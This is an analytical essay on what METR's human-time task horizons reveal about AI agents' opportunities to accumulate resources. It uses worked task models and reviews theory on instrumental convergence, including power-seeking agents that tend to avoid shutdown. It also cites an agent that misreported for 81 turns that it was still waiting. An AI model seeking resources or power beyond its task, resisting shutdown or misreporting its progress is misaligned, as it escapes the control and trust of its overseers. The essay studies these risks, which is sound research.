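# What human-time task horizons do and do not reveal about accumulation opportunities

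## What a task horizon measures, and why tasks of equal length can differ in kind

A task horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, introduced the measure in its present form in March 2025. METR's chart of horizons against model release dates has since become a standard way to describe how fast AI is progressing.

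Someone with a year's work often begins by raising money, hiring people or buying tools, because the early effort helps later in the same project, while someone with an afternoon's work simply does it. But a task can also take a person a long time for reasons unrelated to whether gathering resources first would help. As task horizons lengthen from minutes to days or even a week, they are therefore evidence that AI models are nearing the point where they would benefit from first gathering money, computing power, access or helpers only if human completion time tracks that benefit.

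### The fitted curve

Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task. For most of its tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt the work against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. To get from these results to a horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted one curve per model:

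P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human completion time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, which is all that "50%" means. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.6 per doubling (so the logarithms are to base 2). The formula then gives a success rate of about 65% for a two-hour task, which is one doubling below the horizon, about 35% for an eight-hour task, and about 14% for a 32-hour task. The success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 48 minutes or less, a fifth of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Because success falls gradually with task length, a model with a four-hour horizon still fails many one-hour tasks.

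The fit uses very little information about each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data as a table with one row per run, recording the AI, the task, the attempt, whether it succeeded, and the task's human time. The only other input is a weight that keeps large families of similar tasks from dominating. The table does not record whether a person spent eight hours debugging, reading documentation or building a better tool.

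Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for models. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a success rate near 50% at a given length is largely an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

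### Where horizons stand

Kwa and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 (early 2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Between those models, the horizon doubled fairly steadily every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). It then grew faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) lists about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the latter with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. By May 2026, METR's chart carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used.

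METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), relaying The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older 207-day pace. These figures are second-hand and should be treated as approximate. The growth rate seems more reliable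 than the horizon lengths. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons were less robust.

A week-long horizon also holds only for the kind of work in the test. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, wrote in a note for METR that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of poor perception. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in the November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research inside those companies are far shorter than the chart implies. The measured horizon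 has grown quickly, but "a week" means a week of well-specified, mostly technical work that someone can check.

### Four other lengths

The word "horizon" invites confusion with other quantities, and some of them matter more for accumulation than the task horizon does.

Kwa describes a task horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not itself work for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several.

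The number of steps is more closely related to task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justified measuring length by noting that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), Rein, a METR researcher, offered the number of actions a task requires as one intuition for what length captures, though he called it hard to pin down. But the number of steps an agent takes can be far out of proportion to the time a person would need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was located. It asked the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions over 22 minutes, for an errand that a person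 would settle with one message. The paper points out that repeated failure can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run may be evidence of a mistake rather than a demanding task.

A task horizon also differs from the length of a training episode. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked, an episode is one attempt from the starting position to the reset. Developers measure its length in steps, tokens or machine time. A model trained on two-hour episodes could still complete tasks that take a person a full working day, because it could work faster. Episode length does matter for accumulation, because training can directly reward gathering resources only if the benefit arrives before the reset.

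Finally, the planning horizon is how far ahead an agent weighs consequences. Theorists often set it with a discount factor, a number slightly below one that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one; at 0.999, it counts for about 90%. An agent that gives next week little weight has little reason to invest for it, however difficult the tasks it can do. A model might also finish a forty-hour task by choosing one sensible next step after another, without considering distant consequences, so its planning horizon can't be inferred from its task horizon.

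### From convergent goals to accumulation opportunities

The expectation that AI agents might gather resources comes from an argument about goals. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom used the name "instrumental convergence" for the general thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, more computing power and money can help a system built to prove theorems or one built to sell shoes. The thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, but it doesn't establish whether gathering resources is worthwhile in any particular task, since doing so always takes at least some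 time.

The relevant property of a particular task is whether it offers an accumulation opportunity, which requires two things. The environment must let the agent acquire means, that is, anything that makes later work faster or possible (money, computing power, access, tools, data, helpers), and before the task ends, those means must make up for the time and resources spent acquiring them. Suppose a man has to carry boxes out of a warehouse, and fetching a trolley would take him twenty minutes and save him one minute per box. Fetching it would lose him ten minutes overall if he had ten boxes to move, but save him more than six hours if he had four hundred.

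In the warehouse, more work does mean more reason to accumulate, which is probably why the step from long horizons to accumulation looks so natural. But the example holds everything except the number of boxes fixed. A comparison between tasks of different kinds has no such guarantee, and there are at least five reasons why a job can take a person a long time:

- Its steps depend on one another. Untangling a long fishing line fills an evening because each knot comes within reach only after the last one is out, and a second pair of hands barely helps.
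- There is simply a lot of it. Six hundred wedding envelopes take one person two days to address, and five friends finish them in a fifth of the time.
- The person has to search. Someone who has lost a ring in the house may look for hours, though a lucky guess would have ended the job in the first minute.
- The person has to learn. A woman who is settling a relative's estate for the first time spends weeks finding out what the law requires and an hour on the forms.
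- The job rewards building up means. A gardener who must keep a plot alive through a dry summer spends the first week laying a pipe from the stream. That week the pipe does nothing for the plants, and on every later day it saves her an hour of carrying cans.

Most real work mixes these, and the measured time is their total. Learning can account for much of it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. The issues were the same, so much of the contractors' extra time presumably went on learning the code. An AI model may need none of that time if its training covered the relevant knowledge, or it may need more than a person does.

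When Daniel Filan interviewed Rein, he pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise so that task length comes closer to measuring something like agency. He also conceded that the suite's tasks vary somewhat in how much expertise they require. One long task is to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. He described this task as more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy", since much of the difficulty is knowing which published attack to adapt.

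METR deliberately excludes one of the five, bulk. Asked whether a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would make a thousand-hour task, it answers that they would make a one-hour task done a thousand times. It wants coherent units of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". This rule also excludes the simplest kind of search, such as looking for a few facts in ten million words of text, because many readers could divide the pages among themselves. Bulk should therefore contribute little to a long human time in METR's suite. This matters for the trolley argument because bulk made the trolley worthwhile.

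Tasks that pass the rule can still differ in kind. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This work is mostly dependent steps, with some search and learning, and extra means would do little to shorten it. The gardener's summer would also pass. The later watering depends on the pipe-laying, so she can't hand the two jobs to different people to do independently. If we know only that a task takes a skilled person forty hours, we can't tell whether the hours went on dependent steps, search, learning or building up means.

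## Worked models: tasks of equal length, only one of which rewards building up means

Three invented tasks, each simple enough to solve with arithmetic, show how much jobs of the same length can differ.

- Task A is a chain of 38 one-hour steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, and nothing the worker could buy shortens any of them.
- In task B, a worker has to deliver 100 units of some product. She makes one unit an hour by hand. At any point she can trade ten finished units for a machine, which adds one unit an hour for the rest of the job.
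- Task C is the same as task B, except that a machine costs 60 units.

Only task B rewards building up means. A person who makes the best use of what is available needs 38 hours for A, a little over 38 for B and 100 for C.

### Task A and the half-life of an agent

The length of task A is the total time a person needs for its 38 steps. If an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing is p³⁸. A 99% success rate per step gives it a 68% chance, and 95% gives only 14%. For an even chance, it needs about 98.2% per step.

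Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same reasoning to explain METR's results. He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate λ, meaning a fixed chance of failing per unit of human time. Take a task that lasts t hours for a person and divide it into n equal slices. The agent survives each slice with probability 1 − λt/n, and all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, this approaches

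P(success) = exp(−λt)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so each agent has a half-life, ln 2/λ, which is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. In other words, the half-life is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is −ln(p)/λ, and λ cancels when we divide one horizon by another:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

An agent with a 50% chance of completing task A would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 12 hours. It would complete a 76-step chain 25% of the time, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

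METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its data at the time, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord judged close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that his exponential curve predicts. His curve also fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. If he was right, most of METR's long tasks might resemble task A, and growing horizons would be weak evidence about accumulation.

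### Whether the hazard is constant

The ratio of horizons is a weaker test than it looks. As METR (2026) points out, the 80% and 50% horizons both come from one curve with two parameters, so they are not fully independent estimates. Ord also noticed that the people in METR's data did not follow his law. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours if the hazard is constant, but their actual rate there was above 20%. (Ord gives 6% instead of 0.4%, because he halved the rate with each doubling of the time, whereas a constant hazard squares it.)

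In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents too. He had seen fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the overall scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for people. The ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is 0.32 at k = 1 and 0.15 at k = 0.6. Kwa and colleagues' observed ratios, from about 0.17 to 0.25, lie between the two. But Ord also reported that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predict an agent can do with 99% reliability. Choosing between them would require evidence from very easy tasks, and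 METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A better-fitting curve would not fix a deeper problem, which Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. A curve drawn across many tasks can look like a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half would succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks. If a single constant hazard applied to all tasks, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 45% squared, or 20%. The agent would instead succeed on 36%, because nearly all its successes at that length come from the easier half.

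Real tasks of the same length do differ in this way, and not only for GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If human time were all that mattered and runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. They also found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the hazard per human minute were constant, difficulty would rise steeply over that range. An agent with a half-life of ten minutes, for example, would succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks but 12.5% of half-hour tasks.

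Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve of METR's form or of the Weibull form can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however good the data. Zhao proposes using repeated runs instead. Suppose an agent attempts the same one-hour task twice. With a constant hazard, succeeding both times is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a fresh run, so two successes are less likely than one two-hour success. If the hazard rises, they are more likely. Zhao therefore estimated how long a single task would have to be for one success on it to be as likely as two successes on the original. A length more than twice the original points to a falling hazard, and a length less than twice the original points to a rising one.

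In METR's public data, no model's 95% interval was entirely above a factor of two, so the test gave no evidence that hazards fall. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, the intervals from runs in different batches were entirely below two, which suggests a rising hazard. The second release gave weaker evidence of a rise. Three of the five models that Zhao could test this way had intervals entirely below two. None of the ten most capable models in that release did when Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with stopwatch timings.

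These results are tentative. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Even a clear result below two might only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao suggests checking this by testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

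The success curves therefore don't show that METR's long tasks are chains like task A. Even a constant hazard rate wouldn't show this, because in Ord's model the chance of success depends only on total human time, however the work divides into parts. An agent with a half-life of 38 hours has a 50% chance of completing task A and almost the same chance of completing task B, which takes a person 38.3 hours when done the best way.

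### Task B: when to stop buying

The mathematics of task B comes from *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito et al., 2018), a study of the computer game of the same name. In the game, a player bakes cookies and spends them on items that bake more cookies. The paper works out the fastest way to reach a target. It first proves that a player who plans to buy another item should do so as soon as she has enough cookies for it, because an item bought earlier has longer to produce. Every optimal plan therefore has a buying phase followed by a waiting phase with no purchases. With only one kind of item for sale, the player just has to decide how many to buy.

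In task B, earning the first machine takes ten hours. The second takes five hours, because the worker now makes two units an hour, and the third takes three hours and twenty minutes. Once she has k machines she makes k + 1 units an hour and fills the order at that rate, so the total time is

T(k) = 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) + 100/(k + 1)

| Machines bought | Hours buying | Hours filling the order | Total hours |
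|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 15 | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 20 | 40.8 |
| 8 | 27.2 | 11.1 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 28.3 | 10 | 38.3 |
| 19 | 35.5 | 5 | 40.5 |

Demaine and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. Let M be the target, y the price of a machine, x the rate it adds and G the current rate. Buying one more machine and then waiting takes y/G + M/(G + x) hours, while waiting straight away takes M/G. The purchase is worthwhile if the former is no longer than the latter, which simplifies to

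M/y ≥ 1 + G/x

With task B's numbers, this condition becomes 10 ≥ 1 + G, so buying machines saves time until the worker makes nine units an hour. She reaches that rate with eight machines, and buying a ninth would take exactly as much time as it would save.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few purchases. The first machine saves 40 hours, the eighth saves about eight minutes, and the first four together give 96% of the possible saving. In the real game, each purchase also raises the price of the next by 15%. If the same happened in task B, the worker would do best to stop at four machines, and the job would take 44 hours. An agent could therefore get nearly all of the time savings available in task B while acquiring rather little.

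The benefit also arrives late. A worker who buys eight machines delivers nothing for the first 27 hours, and she doesn't get ahead of where she would have been without machines until about 30.5 hours. If the job stopped at 30 hours and paid by the unit, she would have 25 units with eight machines and 30 by hand. Three machines would be best, with 47 units. Buying eight is worthwhile only for someone who expects the work to continue long enough and cares about the result at the end.

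Task B also shows that a longer job gives more reason to accumulate if, as with the trolley, only the size of the job changes. For an order of fewer than 20 units, even the first machine isn't worth buying. Buying machines saves 29% of the time on an order of 40 units, 62% on 100 and 77% on 200. Doubling the order from 100 to 200 units adds 100 hours if the work is done by hand, but only about seven hours under the best plan. The increase is small because the shortest time grows with the logarithm of the target, as Demaine and colleagues' approximation for large targets, (y/x)(ln(M/y) + 1), shows. For task B itself, the approximation gives 33 hours, about five too few.

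The game is much simpler than most real investments because its machines never break and the player knows exactly what they will produce. Capital theory and the formal theorems on power-seeking treat investments more generally. Demaine and colleagues list relating the model to real situations as one direction for future work.

### Task C and what the recorded time leaves out

In task C, the worker needs 60 hours to earn a machine and then 50 hours to make the 100 units, for a total of 110 hours. Without a machine she finishes in 100. Buying more machines wouldn't help, because Demaine and colleagues prove that if the next purchase fails their test, every longer series of purchases takes longer still. With two machines, for example, the job would take 123 hours. The worker should therefore buy nothing unless the price falls below the break-even point of 50 units.

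So the task with the longest human time offers no accumulation opportunity, although means are for sale in it. Counting steps doesn't identify the task that does offer one either. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires, not as human time. If each unit the worker makes herself counts as one step, A has 38 steps, B has about 46 (38 units by hand and eight purchases) and C has 100.

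The recorded time also depends on what the person being timed is allowed to do. If she may not buy machines, or doesn't notice that she can, her recorded time for task B is 100 hours. B then has the same recorded length as C, and more than twice that of A. An AI agent that is free to buy machines would face a "100-hour task" that takes 38 hours when done well. So what METR's professionals were allowed to do matters for interpreting its human times.

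A simple measure for comparing the tasks, devised here only for illustration, is the share of time saved by building up means:

share saved = (T₀ − T*) / T₀

T₀ is the shortest time in which a worker can finish the task without acquiring anything, and T* is the shortest time if she may acquire whatever the task offers. The share is 0% for A, 62% for B and 0% for C. If a task is impossible without some means, such as access to a locked building, T₀ is infinite and the share is 100%. Calculating the share requires both times for each task, but a benchmark records only one.

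The share can also differ between a person and an AI agent. Suppose an agent makes ten units an hour in task B without machines, so it finishes in ten hours. If it buys a machine, it spends an hour earning it and about nine hours and five minutes on the order, so it takes about five minutes longer overall. An agent three times as fast as the person would still save 30%. Since agents are typically faster than people on the tasks they complete, an opportunity that is large for a person may be small or absent for an agent.

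The comparison changes if the agent can buy copies of itself. If it can buy a copy that works as fast as the original for ten units, all the times in the table shrink by the same factor and the saving stays at 62%. An agent's speed reduces the value of means that work at a human pace, but not the value of means whose output grows with the agent's.

Buying machines could raise an agent's chance of finishing the task as well as save time. If Ord's constant hazard applied to every hour of making units, an agent with a half-life of 38 hours would have a 50% chance of finishing task B with eight machines but only a 16% chance by hand, because working by hand takes 100 hours. This assumes that buying and running machines is no riskier than other work, and real purchases may well add risks. Still, an agent that often makes mistakes could have more reason to shorten its work than a reliable person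 does.

### When a task mixes both kinds of work

One objection is that real jobs mix A and B. A programming project contains debugging, where each step depends on the last, and repetitive work that is quicker overall if you write a script first. If most jobs contained some of each, a long task would usually offer some opportunity to accumulate, and its length might still be a rough guide to how much.

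In another job, a worker must first deliver 40 units on the terms of task B, then complete ten dependent one-hour steps. The fastest way to deliver the units is to acquire two or three machines, which takes 28.3 hours including production. The steps bring the total to 38.3 hours, the same as for task B. Without machines the job would take 50 hours, so building up means saves 23%. Even if machines took no time to acquire, the saving could not exceed 80%, because the ten hours of dependent steps would remain.

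Other combinations take equally long:

| Dependent steps (hours) | Units to deliver | Shortest total (hours) | Total without buying (hours) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (task A) | 0 | 38 | 38 | 0% |
| 18.3 | 20 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 0% |
| 10 | 40 | 38.3 | 50 | 23% |
| 7.5 | 50 | 38.3 | 57.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 100 (task B) | 38.3 | 100 | 62% |

The job has at least two unknowns, the hours of dependent steps and the size of the order, and the total is only one number. Even someone who knew the price and speed of the machines couldn't work back from 38.3 hours to the right row, and in practice those would be unknown too.

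The objection does hold if jobs of a given length tend to contain the two kinds of work in similar proportions, or if the proportions change regularly with length. Length would then predict the average opportunity, though not the opportunity in any one task. But the times alone can't show whether the proportions are regular. Someone would have to look at what the tasks contain, or have people of similar skill do the same job under two rules, one allowing purchases and the other forbidding them. The job with ten dependent steps would take 38.3 hours with purchases and 50 without, a saving of about 23%.

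## General theory: what the payoff from building up means depends on

In tasks A, B and C the goal was known, so we could calculate whether buying machines was worthwhile. The theory of power-seeking addresses the broader question of what an agent would tend to do if we knew nothing about its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical answer. That answer depends on which situations the agent can reach and how much weight it gives the future, not on how long a person would need to do the task.

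### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have a finite number of states. Actions move the agent between states, and a reward function assigns each state a reward that the agent receives whenever it is there. A discount factor, γ, reduces the value of later rewards. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the largest discounted total reward that the agent can expect to collect starting from that state.

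Power is supposed to be useful for many different goals, so the definition averages over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches one.

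Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a landing, from which the agent can enter any one of three rooms and must then stay there. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The left room's reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. From the landing, the agent can choose the room with the highest reward. The highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the landing's POWER is 3/4.

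The probability that going right is optimal also depends on the discount factor γ, because the agent has to spend a step on the landing first. For this map, the probability is 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) compares the landing with the left room, so it is equally likely to prefer either. At γ = 0.9 the probability is 72.5%, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches one.

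These numbers would be the same whether each move took a person a minute or a month. The number of moves doesn't matter by itself either. A corridor of a thousand states with no side doors has a POWER of 1/2, the same as the left room, because the agent has nothing to choose. Task A, the chain of 38 dependent steps, resembles such a corridor. If a corridor of 100 states separated the landing from its three rooms, the landing's POWER would be 0.59 at γ = 0.99 and 0.73 at γ = 0.999. The delay reduces the value of the later choice by an amount that depends on the agent's discounting.

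Time could matter indirectly if an agent discounted by the clock instead of by the step. Its discount factor per step would then be lower on a map where each move took longer. But the relevant time would be the agent's own, and a longer delay would make the right door less attractive.

### What the theorems prove

The theorems start with any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, without assuming that the rewards are independent random numbers. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in Turner and colleagues' sense, if at least as many of the shuffled versions count for it as against it. For example, suppose the four rooms give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The left room has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so going right is better in the other 18.

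Turner and colleagues prove that if the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal. The copy has to be exact, and they concede that this condition is hard to satisfy. Even the two-door map doesn't meet it, because an agent can stay in the left room from the moment it enters but can't stay on the landing.

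Another theorem has looser requirements for the map but covers only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Given two sets of places where they could stay or keep circulating, such agents tend to end up in the larger one. The same reasoning suggests that they tend to avoid being shut down, since maps often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

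Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources when γ is close to one. They also show that a state with more POWER, meaning one that is better on average across goals, can be the wrong one to head for under most of those goals. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and an alternative leads to a state with 2/3, yet the alternative is optimal with probability 2/3.

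### When more power isn't worth pursuing

Fetching the trolley was worthwhile only if it saved more time than it took. Gallow makes the same point about power in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only make you wait longer.

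One answer to Gallow is that a very capable AI could acquire resources with only minor downsides. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides minor already assumes something about its desires. His reply works well if we know nothing about the agent's goals, but it is weaker for a task with a stated goal and a deadline, where we can count the hours or dollars spent acquiring resources.

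Gallow also proves that in a one-off choice, an agent with randomly selected desires is equally likely to prefer either of two options. This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' results, which rely on choices that come later. The landing beats the left room only because the agent will get to choose among three rooms. For choices made in sequence, Gallow too finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later.

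Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. This bias can work against gathering power, because acquiring power opens up more possible plans, but those plans are often less predictable. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, a reader raised a particular case, and Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the thesis. He describes an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some others too, a random goal is more likely to favour the first position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, almost every goal favours the first position, and the agent would accept at least a small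 sacrifice or risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power might have this effect, though Tarsney says treating them this way "involves quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening up others.

With trade-offs like these, it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney's proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and dislikes one should choose the first position, because it guarantees an outcome the agent likes, while the second does so only 92% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that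 outcome instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict such choices without information about the agent's goals.

He adds that this matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. The theory therefore predicts more about an agent that could take over the world than about one that could make only a small gain, such as renting a second server. Most accumulation opportunities in ordinary work are much closer to these small gains.

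Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the way the theorems count states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. The two-door map has the same problem. If we redraw the left room as ten separate corners, in any of which the agent can settle, there are ten final states on the left and three on the right. For an agent that cares about the long run, going left is then best in 77% of shuffles, even though the building hasn't changed. A sensible agent would presumably value the ten corners about equally, but then we can no longer predict what it will do from the number of states.

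Thorstad also doubts that shuffled values reveal much about a real agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that preference isn't mere luck. Training likewise makes some values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They present their result as what to expect without prior information, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

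Defenders have a better answer when the task is known, because they don't need to shuffle rewards. In task B, buying machines saves time because of their price, their output and the size of the order, none of which depends on how someone divides the world into states. But defenders then lose the theorems' generality, because each task needs its own calculation.

### How far ahead an agent has to look

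Means often pay off long after an agent acquires them, but the agent may not need a long planning horizon to learn to acquire them. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a reason to think this. The paper examines why standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which explore largely at random, solve some games easily and fail at others.

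Their explanation uses a simple learner. At each point in a game, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays randomly to the end, repeats this m times and averages the scores. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. If A actions are available at every step, the effective horizon is

H = k + log m / log A

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible while giving the learner at least an even chance of finding the best strategy. For an episode of T steps, the practice it needs is T² × A^H steps. In the worst case, by contrast, the practice required grows with A^T, so an effective horizon far below T makes a game much easier to learn.

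When only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode, because random play almost never finds that sequence. When every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short and barely grows with the length of the episode. It stays short even if all the points arrive at the end, because a correct first action still raises the average score when the actions after it are random. The learner can therefore recognise that action without working out the rest of the episode.

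Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 environments from Atari games, Procgen video games and simple grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, a learner with accurate averages needed to consider only one action at a time. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon was at most 10.2, and two standard algorithms solved this part of the game in under 1.5 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵. Across the environments that the algorithm PPO solved, the amount of practice predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula, which uses the full length of the episode.

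An investment can be easy to learn for the same reason. Suppose the worker in task B had a fixed 100 hours and earned money for each unit. If she bought a machine at hour 10, she would give up ten units and the machine would produce 90 more by the end, whatever else she did. She could learn that the purchase helps by trying it and then acting at random, even though most of the benefit comes days later. But suppose she could instead buy a licence that pays only if she then makes twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options. If she chose at random, she would get them all right about once in a million attempts, so the licence would look worthless.

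The effective horizon measures how hard an environment is to learn, so it doesn't show whether an investment is worthwhile. The original analysis also leaves out environments with random events, which a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), covers. A more serious limitation for language models is that the measure ignores generalisation, in which an agent uses what it learned in one situation to act well in a similar one. A model that has read about businesses may not need to discover by trial and error that equipment can pay for itself.

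### An older attempt to measure investment by time

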